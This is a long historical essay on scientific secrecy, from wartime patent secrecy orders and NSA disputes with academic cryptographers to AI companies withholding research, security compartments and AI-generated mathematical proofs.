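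Berkner also worried that secrecy prevented the chance combinations of ideas that lead to discoveries. Even General Groves had partly conceded this in 1946, when he told a Senate committee that scientists do better work when they know about related fields, but he thought military security mattered more in atomic research.

The rules also applied to people who had nothing to do with weapons. Geneticists studying radiation at Brookhaven needed FBI clearance. Visitors assumed that the laboratory was making bombs, and a scientist there told a reporter in 1967 that every year someone on a tour asked the staff to quit "kidding" and say where the bombs were being made.

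### MIT and Stanford give up their laboratories

In 1967 the University of Pennsylvania gave up two secret contracts for research on chemical and biological weapons after students and professors protested. The protests soon spread to other universities. On 4 March 1969 researchers and students at MIT stopped work for a day to discuss the military uses of science. Many of them objected to the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft but was also designing one for Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with several warheads.

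MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to consider the future of the Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories, which together made up about half of the institute's budget. The panel wanted to keep both and move them towards civilian problems. This was difficult because no civilian agency would pay for engineering on the scale that the armed forces did. In November 1969 police broke up a demonstration outside the Instrumentation Laboratory, and the following spring Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. It became independent in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which was on an air force base some miles from the campus.

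At Stanford, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969. The university soon adopted rules that excluded nearly all classified research from campus. Its trustees also cut their ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation they had founded in 1946 and still controlled. The institute became independent in 1970.

Many protesters had not asked the universities to give up their laboratories. The Stanford students wanted the university to take firmer control of the institute and stop its work on chemical weapons and counter-insurgency. At MIT, the linguist Noam Chomsky, who sat on Johnson's panel, argued for keeping the laboratories on campus, where people could see and oppose their work. He argued that if the universities sold or released them, the same work would continue with fewer critics nearby.

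Chomsky turned out to be mostly right. The two separations seem to have moved much more secret work than they stopped, though some individual projects ended. Draper Laboratory stayed in Cambridge, close to MIT, and later designed guidance for the Trident submarine missiles. MIT students could still do research there. The Stanford Research Institute also kept its military customers.

After classified research moved off campus, a professor at Stanford no longer had colleagues down the corridor whose results he could not ask about, and students were less likely to pick up habits of secrecy before choosing a career that required them. Scientists who wanted to do classified work had to go to an institution where everyone else did it too. This probably strengthened the norms of secrecy there and of openness at universities. The separation also left universities with less classified work to lose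 when they later argued with the government about secrecy.

### How a patent secrecy order works

The government could also impose secrecy on people who had never agreed to it. An inventor who applies for a patent has to explain the invention to the patent office, which normally publishes the explanation and grants the inventor a temporary monopoly in return. Under a secrecy order, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose what is in the application.

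Congress first allowed secrecy orders on patent applications in 1917 and renewed the power in July 1940 (NBER 2019). In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) describes how the wartime programme worked. Applications went first to one of 65 examining divisions. If a division's chief examiner thought an invention had to do with national defence, he forwarded the application to a special office, where staff from four government agencies reviewed it. One reviewer explained that he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the information could be useful to the enemy.

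Any one of the four agencies could bring about a secrecy order by recommending it, but all four had to agree to cancel one, which could take two to six months. An official admitted that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. The inventor received a standard letter that gave no means of appeal and suggested offering the invention to the government in the hope of later payment. From 1941, anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

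Secrecy orders could put a company's foreign patent rights at risk. National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain unless it went ahead with an application there, which the American secrecy order on the same invention prohibited.

In August 1945, officials agreed to cancel nearly all the secrecy orders on inventions on 30 November. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, and most of those concerned nuclear energy. Some of the same officials doubted that the programme should continue in peacetime, because they feared it would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. Congress made it permanent anyway in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act kept the penalties but limited each order to a renewable term of one year and allowed inventors to appeal.

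During the war, the patent office issued secrecy orders on about one in 25 patent applications. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, it held back between a quarter and a third of all applications filed from 1942 to 1944. The office has used this power much less since the war. Between 2005 and 2015, it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

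### What the wartime orders cost

Secret research usually has no open counterpart to compare it with. The wartime secrecy orders allow a better comparison than most cases because they covered more than 11,000 patent applications from many industries, and nearly all the orders ended on one day. Gross searched the records of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 of the applications, about three quarters of the likely total. The patent office had granted 6,353 of them by 1979. Gross left out Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

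Officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with all the others would have made secrecy look beneficial. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year, or 2.6 more citations on an average of 4.6. Gross therefore also used 13,131 patents that the agencies had reviewed and decided to leave open, and compared inventions that had been secret for a long time with others that had been secret only briefly. Since most secrecy orders ended together, an application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. An order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940 or 1941, doubling it, but made almost no difference to one filed in 1945.

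The long secrecy seems to have reduced later invention, and Gross describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a note by a Washington technology policy think tank, reports that in a May 2019 draft of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. In this period patent examiners, rather than inventors, added most citations, to identify closely related inventions. Fewer citations therefore suggest that fewer people went on to invent something related, which is a stronger result than finding that fewer people had read the patent.

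The comparison assumes that the secret inventions of 1940 and 1945 were about equally promising. Gross checked the length of the patents, which tends to correlate with later citations, and found it stable through the war. But the agencies put orders on about 25 per cent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. If they had lowered their threshold for what counted as sensitive, the later secret patents would be weaker on average, and the comparison would understate the harm from long secrecy. If the examiners had instead started to forward only the most important applications, it would overstate the harm. The 15 per cent is best read as a sign of real harm and a rough estimate of its size.

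For the effect on companies, Gross looked at whether each one filed any patents in a given field during five-year periods before and after the war. In simplified form, his model is

*Y* = *a* + *d* + *bS*

Here *Y* is 1 if the company patented in that field during the period and 0 if it did not. *S* is the share of its wartime applications in the field that received secrecy orders. The term *a* allows for lasting differences between companies and fields, and *d* for changes that affected every company in a period. Gross estimated *b* separately for each period. It shows how patenting changed for the companies with the most orders compared with those that had few. He included only companies that received at least one order, so that the ones he compared did more similar work.

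After the war, companies with a high share of secret patent applications were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was mainly among companies that had filed fewer than 20 patents before 1940 and those without a contract from the government's wartime research office. A small company without a government customer might have had nothing else to sell, while a large contractor could sell a secret invention to the army or move its engineers to another project.

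A fall in military demand could explain some of this, because companies with many secret applications tended to work in fields that mattered to the war. But research contractors should have felt it most, and the effect was mostly in companies without contracts. It is harder to tell whether the companies invented less or only patented less and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks they cut or redirected their research, because the companies that changed were small, and large ones would find it easier to switch to trade secrets.

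He also tested whether the secrecy orders kept products off the market. He took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Normally about one in ten appeared in a catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they were about as likely to appear as the others. The test covers only one company, though Du Pont received more secrecy orders than any other in the industry.

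The secrecy orders kept inventions hidden. Gross traced new words from the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in other patents or in print until after the war. He used titles rather than full text because scanning errors had put words such as "radar" into nineteenth-century patents. His findings are good evidence that the information stayed out of public view, but they don't show whether foreign spies obtained it or what Germany or Japan would have done with it. Nobody can therefore measure the military benefit in the same units as the lost inventions.

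### The NSA and academic cryptographers

In the summer of 1977 the two kinds of control, over patents and over exports, began to affect university research on codes. American law treated cryptographic equipment as a munition, and the rules also covered technical information about it. Giving such information to a foreigner counted as an export and might require a licence. On 7 July Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its journals and conferences on cryptography might be breaking this law. He mentioned a symposium planned for that October at Cornell University. Meyer wrote as a private member, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA, which said that he had acted on his own.

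The IEEE told authors that they were responsible for obeying the law. University researchers therefore had to guess whether a lecture on number theory counted as an arms export. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered readers of *Scientific American* a free copy of their paper on the RSA cipher. Thousands wrote in, and the three delayed sending copies for some months while they waited for legal advice.

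Martin Hellman also consulted a lawyer at Stanford, who thought that publication was legal but was less sure that the university could protect students if the government prosecuted them. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had been due to speak at Cornell, but Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him in silence. Nobody was prosecuted. The following year, lawyers at the Department of Justice advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists outside government to get permission before publishing their ideas. Officials did not publicise this opinion at the time, so it did little to reassure those scientists.

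In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions at the NSA's request. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had designed a cipher device with support from the National Science Foundation. The other went to Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle who had developed a cheap voice scrambler with three partners, using their own money. Both men risked prison if they discussed their inventions, but both publicly objected to the orders. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, argued that the order violated academic freedom and took the case to officials in Washington.

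The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Both orders were short compared with those of the wartime programme, but Davida, a professor, had a university to argue for him, and his order ended first. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called it a bureaucratic error. Secrecy orders were also poorly suited to this kind of research. They could stop Davida from describing his device, but they gave the NSA no power over a mathematician who published a theorem without applying for a patent.

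### Voluntary review and Davida's dissent

In a speech in January 1979, NSA director Bobby Inman argued that open research on cryptography could help foreign governments protect their messages and could expose weaknesses in American codes. He suggested that the NSA might need powers like those the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information. Academic researchers knew that people outside government needed good ciphers for banking and private communication. Britain's GCHQ had invented public-key encryption before the academics did, but had kept the work secret.

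The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the two sides together in a study group that included Hellman, Davida, Baum and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice. The group rejected a compulsory system, and most members saw the voluntary one as an experiment that might make a harsher law unnecessary.

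Davida wrote a dissent arguing that the group had accepted the NSA's claims of harm without seeing evidence. He feared that researchers and students would leave the field if an intelligence agency reviewed their work, and that the government could easily make a review system compulsory once it existed. He also thought that the public had an interest in strong ciphers, that the NSA did not represent that interest, and that the agency should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers.

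The outcome partly supported each side. The feared law did not follow, and the NSA asked for few changes to the papers it received. Some prominent cryptographers, including Rivest, sent it their work. Others never did and faced no consequences, and the practice faded during the 1980s. An arrangement like this protects little when anyone can opt out. Breit's committee had also relied on consent in 1940, but it worked during a war, had the cooperation of the main journal and promised eventual credit. The 1981 arrangement had none of these advantages, and many leading cryptographers worked abroad.

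One of the last disputes involved Merkle, who had stood silent at Cornell. In 1989 he was working for Xerox, which sent his paper on two new ciphers to the NSA for review. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it. The request had no legal force, but Xerox agreed, probably because it did a good deal of other business with the government. A reviewer had already passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Xerox then let the paper circulate.

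### The Corson report

By then a similar argument had spread to other sciences. Reagan administration officials believed the Soviet Union was building weapons with Western technology, and some blamed open conferences and university exchanges. In January 1982 Inman, who had moved to the CIA, told scientists at a meeting that they should accept review before publication in several more fields or face harsher restrictions later. In August, a few days before an optics conference opened in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to papers scheduled for it, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them.

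The National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies had set up a panel on the question under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell. Some members had long experience of secret work, and intelligence agencies briefed the panel on what the Soviet Union had acquired. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out in September 1982. The panel agreed that a great deal of useful technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. Most came through legal sales, diverted equipment and spying.

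The panel therefore recommended that the country rely mainly on "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through faster research. A 1946 report on wartime science, quoted in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, had already concluded that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy". The same chapter gives some evidence for this view. Observers credited a 1946 decision to release wartime research on microwave electronics and computing with increasing the American lead in both fields. By 1980 about 63 per cent of the world's most important scientific and technical information came from outside the United States, so American secrecy could cover only a minority of it.

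The panel thought that most university research needed no restriction and that a small part needed classification. It also saw a few grey areas in between, and proposed light controls on research that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology was developing fast, with little time between basic science and its application.
- It had direct military uses that someone could identify, or it had both military and civilian uses and involved techniques of production.
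- Giving it to the Soviet Union would bring a significant military benefit in the near future.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had the information protected it as well.

In these areas the government could bar Soviet-bloc visitors from working directly on a project. Researchers would send each paper to the sponsoring agency when they sent it to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to comment or ask for changes, but could stop publication only by classifying the work.

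The fourth condition is demanding because officials must know what foreign laboratories have already done. Critics in the Defense Department fairly objected that the panel's main finding rested on past losses, which could not show what universities would give away in fields that were only starting to matter. But the panel had asked the intelligence agencies for their best evidence, and little of it involved a campus, which supports the panel's finding.

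Universities resisted even the light controls. Defense officials considered giving themselves more power over grey areas than Corson had suggested, and in 1984 the presidents of Stanford, MIT and the California Institute of Technology warned that their universities would turn down research on such terms. The Defense Department wanted their professors' work, which gave the universities the kind of leverage that Oppenheimer's recruits had used against Groves. That autumn the department dropped the idea as far as fundamental research was concerned.

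### National Security Decision Directive 189

Reagan extended this policy to the whole government on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive counts scientific and engineering work as fundamental research, whether basic or applied, if researchers would normally publish the results and share them widely. It excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production. The results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. Where national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government is to control it by classifying it.

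Under the policy, an agency has to decide before it awards a grant whether to classify the research, and review that decision from time to time. If it classifies the project, the university knows the terms and can refuse the money. If it does not, its officials can't later demand the right to approve a paper because the results look sensitive, which removes Corson's grey areas. Classification also requires officials to give a reason and follow a formal procedure, whereas the NSA could make its request to Xerox by telephone.

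The rule allows restrictions that Congress has put into law, so export controls and patent secrecy orders survived. It doesn't cover research that a company pays for. A president can also withdraw or replace a directive without asking Congress. Only a year earlier, the same administration had been moving in the other direction with NSDD-145, a directive of September 1984 that would have given the Defense Department control over "sensitive but unclassified" information from civilian databases. When asked about the threat from foreign agents used to justify NSDD-145, the official believed to be its main author said, "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily".

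Export law later relied on the same definition. The Mondaq legal article *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the export rules for technology with both civil and military uses do not apply to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A professor can therefore discuss such work with a foreign student without a licence. The exemption lapses if the university accepts limits on publication, whether for security or to protect a sponsor's business. This gives universities a strong reason to refuse such limits, even when a researcher would accept them to get the money.

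### The directive in 2026

NSDD-189 is still in force, but Mondaq's article from early 2026 describes growing pressure on its premise that open research is an American strength. Much of that pressure goes back to January 2021, when President Trump signed NSPM-33, a memorandum on protecting federally funded research from foreign governments. The Biden administration kept it and told agencies to collect more information from universities.

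In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, added measures aimed specifically at fundamental research. They include a ban on funding certain companies linked to the Chinese military, more spot checks of awards, and automated tools to look for foreign influence (Edwards, 2026, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*). In August the department ordered 30 universities to audit their partnerships with foreign institutions it had flagged, and to end the problematic ones where necessary. The universities had until 31 August to report, and their federal funding could depend on the result (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*).

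The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, describes American research as open and more secure because of NSPM-33. It calls for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. It also asks agencies to reduce over-classification because it keeps useful experts out of government work.

These measures control whom a researcher may work with and who may receive the money, but they don't give officials the right to stop an unclassified paper, so a university can comply with both them and NSDD-189. A Chinese physicist who loses an American partner can still read what the partner publishes, but the two can no longer learn from each other by working in the same laboratory, which is how scientists pass on much of their tacit knowledge.

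Some members of Congress wanted to go further. A draft amendment to the defence bill for 2026 would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and to report any later work for foreign organisations that were on a government list. Congress did not adopt it.

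## How AI companies came to withhold research

Reagan's directive covers research that the government pays for. AI companies mostly pay for their own, so they can choose whether to publish it. For years they published a great deal, because they recruited from universities and researchers wanted to remain known in their field.

When AI companies began to withhold results, they gave three main reasons: people might misuse a system, competitors might copy it, or foreign governments might steal it. Each reason leads to a different kind of secrecy. A company that fears misuse can publish its method and withhold the finished model. It has to hide the method as well to stay ahead of competitors, and it has to limit what its own staff can see to prevent theft.

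### OpenAI's first exceptions

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015 and promised to encourage its researchers to publish, but its founders privately expected this to change. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

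OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It did not mention competitors as a reason.

The first test came in February 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model, or program trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It published a paper on the method but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

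Other people could still build their own version of GPT-2, since the paper explained how. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University released a copy that cost about $50,000 in computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He wanted to support the habit of stopping to think before a release, in case a later model was dangerous, though he did not think his own was. Leahy had no contract with OpenAI and no law barred the release, so his decision is a clear early example of a secrecy norm in AI.

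It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. The lack of misuse could mean that the precaution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Many researchers at the time suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the delay, because OpenAI published the method and had no product to sell. But in 2020 it began selling online access to its next model, GPT-3, without releasing the model itself. OpenAI said this would let it cut off abusive users, and the sales also brought in money.

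### Silence by default at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, went further than OpenAI. It worked on the mathematical theory of making advanced AI safe. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This reversed the norm at universities, where researchers publish their results unless they have a reason to withhold them.

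Soares worried that a better understanding of AI could help others build powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. He also wanted his researchers to concentrate on their own understanding, without having to explain every idea to outsiders or decide whether it was safe to share. MIRI had no product sales to protect, and theft by a state was not its main concern. MIRI's policy is the closest AI case to Szilard's campaign of 1939, because the researchers themselves feared what others would do with their results.

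Some of the habit predated the announcement. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues had been told not even to ask each other what they were working on. If only the people with secret projects had refused to answer, their refusal would have revealed that they had one. Other people who knew the institute disputed parts of her essay. The rule she describes follows the same logic as the Atomic Energy Commission's "no comment". Besides keeping results from outsiders, it prevented colleagues from helping each other.

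In December 2020 MIRI said that the research had progressed more slowly than it had hoped and that it was looking for other approaches. The problems were very hard, so secrecy may have had nothing to do with the slow progress. But outsiders could not find mistakes in work they had never seen, or learn much from its failure.

### GPT-4 and the competitive motive

In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the mixture of texts used to train it. Its long technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change.

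His ranking fits what OpenAI withheld. Knowing how many processors trained GPT-4 would help a rival company a lot but a spammer little, because the spammer can't afford to train a copy and can pay to use the product instead. The two motives overlap for anyone who thinks a race between companies is dangerous, since anything that slows a competitor then also counts as safety. This makes the safety argument hard for outsiders to assess, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would withhold the same details.

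The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models. It gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, including training data, computing and the effects of a model's use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
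|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |

The researchers changed some of the questions and the list of companies between editions, so the fall in scores overstates how much any one company changed. Scores for 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. IBM's score shows that a business can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM was not competing to build the most capable model and had less to lose from disclosure. The index measures openness about products, so a company could score badly and still publish a lot of research, or do the reverse.

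### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google's experience shows why companies came to see publishing research as a commercial risk. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all modern language models use. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that Google was slow to profit from it.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules for publishing research. Current and former research scientists told the newspaper that papers on generative AI had to wait six months if managers considered them strategic, and that authors often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers under the new rules.

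Sherwood News reports that, according to the former researchers, DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Suppressing an unfavourable comparison damages the literature more than a six-month delay, which gives Google a head start but then lets everyone see the result. If every company published only the tests its own model won, a reader who took the papers at face value would be misled even if each paper was accurate.

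Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory told the *Financial Times* that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that it released papers on security flaws under a responsible disclosure policy rather than blocking them. The same person said the changes would help researchers who were frustrated at spending time on papers that managers would later reject. Refusing a paper early saves work, but it also means that researchers may choose subjects partly by guessing what managers will allow.

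One former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a career killer for a researcher. American weapons scientists had the same complaint about their public résumés. But there is little sign that publication limits drove the later departures from DeepMind. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that their former colleagues blamed burnout, frustration at falling behind, and offers from rivals whose shares might soon be worth a fortune.

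Both men also went to companies that keep important research secret. An AI researcher can move between such companies more easily than a bomb designer could leave Livermore, because several companies want the same skills and can judge a candidate without a publication list. Secrecy probably does more harm to a young researcher whom rival companies have not heard of, or to someone who wants to return to a university.

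### Who can see what inside OpenAI

A company can stop publishing and still let its own staff read nearly everything. OpenAI did roughly this for several years, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat program.

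This arrangement lets engineers reuse each other's code and find out why another team's experiment failed without asking an officer's permission, which John Manley had to do at Los Alamos. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs. But with this openness, one dishonest employee or one stolen password can expose a great deal.

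Some staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about this before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told its employees, but the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. The company says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff. That limits the damage but confirms the critics' point that a channel open to everyone in the company could contain details worth stealing.

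Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" because he feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. According to Reuters's sources, some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

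The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI restricted knowledge of some projects to groups that staff called "tents". While the company was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees checked that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in a shared office. They enforced this compartmentalization in conversation, much as people had in wartime laboratories. OpenAI also put some technology on computers with no internet connection and installed fingerprint scanners.

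The newspaper linked the faster pace of these changes to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training it on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Tents would not have prevented distillation, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. They protect against spies and leaks by staff, and they also keep product plans from competitors, so the security and commercial motives are difficult to separate here too.

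Reuters's account and the reports of tents can both be right, since a company can guard a few projects closely and keep the rest in a shared repository. OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain critical details of its models or their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without the weights, someone who copied the code would still have to pay to train the model.

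But the rest of the code has become easier to exploit. The shared repository was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

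In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The Justice Department charged him with hiding a recording device in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors also say he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not comment to Reuters on the accusations.

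Stricter rules on code would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. The alleged use of the AI tool is more relevant to compartmentalization. If a stranger from another department had asked a clerk for travel documents, the clerk might have wondered why he wanted them, but a search tool returns results to anyone with access unless someone has programmed it not to.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. The conviction is better evidence of theft for a foreign state than anything yet public about OpenAI, and the theft was by an insider at a much older company with a larger security staff.

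Staff also complained that security slows the work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Sources told Reuters that in August the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that effort. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Three of Reuters's sources said it had not done such regular reviews before. Nobody has published figures on how much the tents or the new controls slowed research, so the slowdown is as hard to measure as it was in the Manhattan Project.

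### The withheld mathematics

The sharpest public argument over withheld AI research began over mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI released a written proof, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and a version in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every logical step.

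Competition seems to have decided the timing. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it ran the model on these problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The Paris physicists had hurried in 1939 for a similar reason. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

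Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed that the model had solved more than 100 other open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians, but mathematicians still had to wait for the proofs. A doctoral student in September 2026 knew that a company had solved many problems and had to wonder whether hers was one of them. Lloyd Berkner gave a similar example in 1954, in which a scientist wastes time on a problem that a secret project has already solved.

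OpenAI asked several leading mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI stresses that it has no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI also said in advance that the group would not advise on the pace of its internal work, as quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

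AGMAI asked for more than OpenAI wanted to give. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers could not use. It asked companies that continued such tests to release significant results as soon as possible, in a repository that no AI company controls. It also asked them to name the model, publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and say how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve.

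Readers can learn little about how good a model is from a list of its successes unless they also know how many times it failed. A model that solves 100 problems out of 120 is very different from one that solves 100 out of 10,000, and only the company knows which it has.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It did not name the model or publish the prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Computers had checked only about 300 of the results. Researchers found explanations that made no sense and results that others had already published. OpenAI soon logged several corrections in public, including retractions.

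Some mathematicians objected that OpenAI had released too much. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and urged others to stop working with OpenAI. The company had also been criticised for keeping proofs secret. The two criticisms are compatible, because in both cases other people were left unable to judge the work. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians nevertheless believed to be correct.

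### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the proofs of two. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists use the theory successfully, but mathematicians had never proved that it "exists", meaning that someone can construct it without contradictions or approximations. Proving this is half of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to five physicists under David Gross, a Nobel laureate, and they decided to keep it private while they checked it.

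| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The model produces a written proof | 0 |
| 16 October | OpenAI finishes the Lean version | 37 |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result | 47 |
| 10 November | The committee publishes the Lean version | 62 |
| 25 November | The committee releases the written proof | 77 |

In a statement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. The committee wanted to check that the proof was correct and gave fair credit to earlier work. The stated reasons for this delay did not include misuse, competition or theft.

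It had good reason to be cautious, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is the theorem that was announced. For example, Lean would accept a valid proof that some number above 100 exists, even if the author had promised to prove that a prime above 100 exists. A study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had already found that the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work did not correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thought that the code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different ones.

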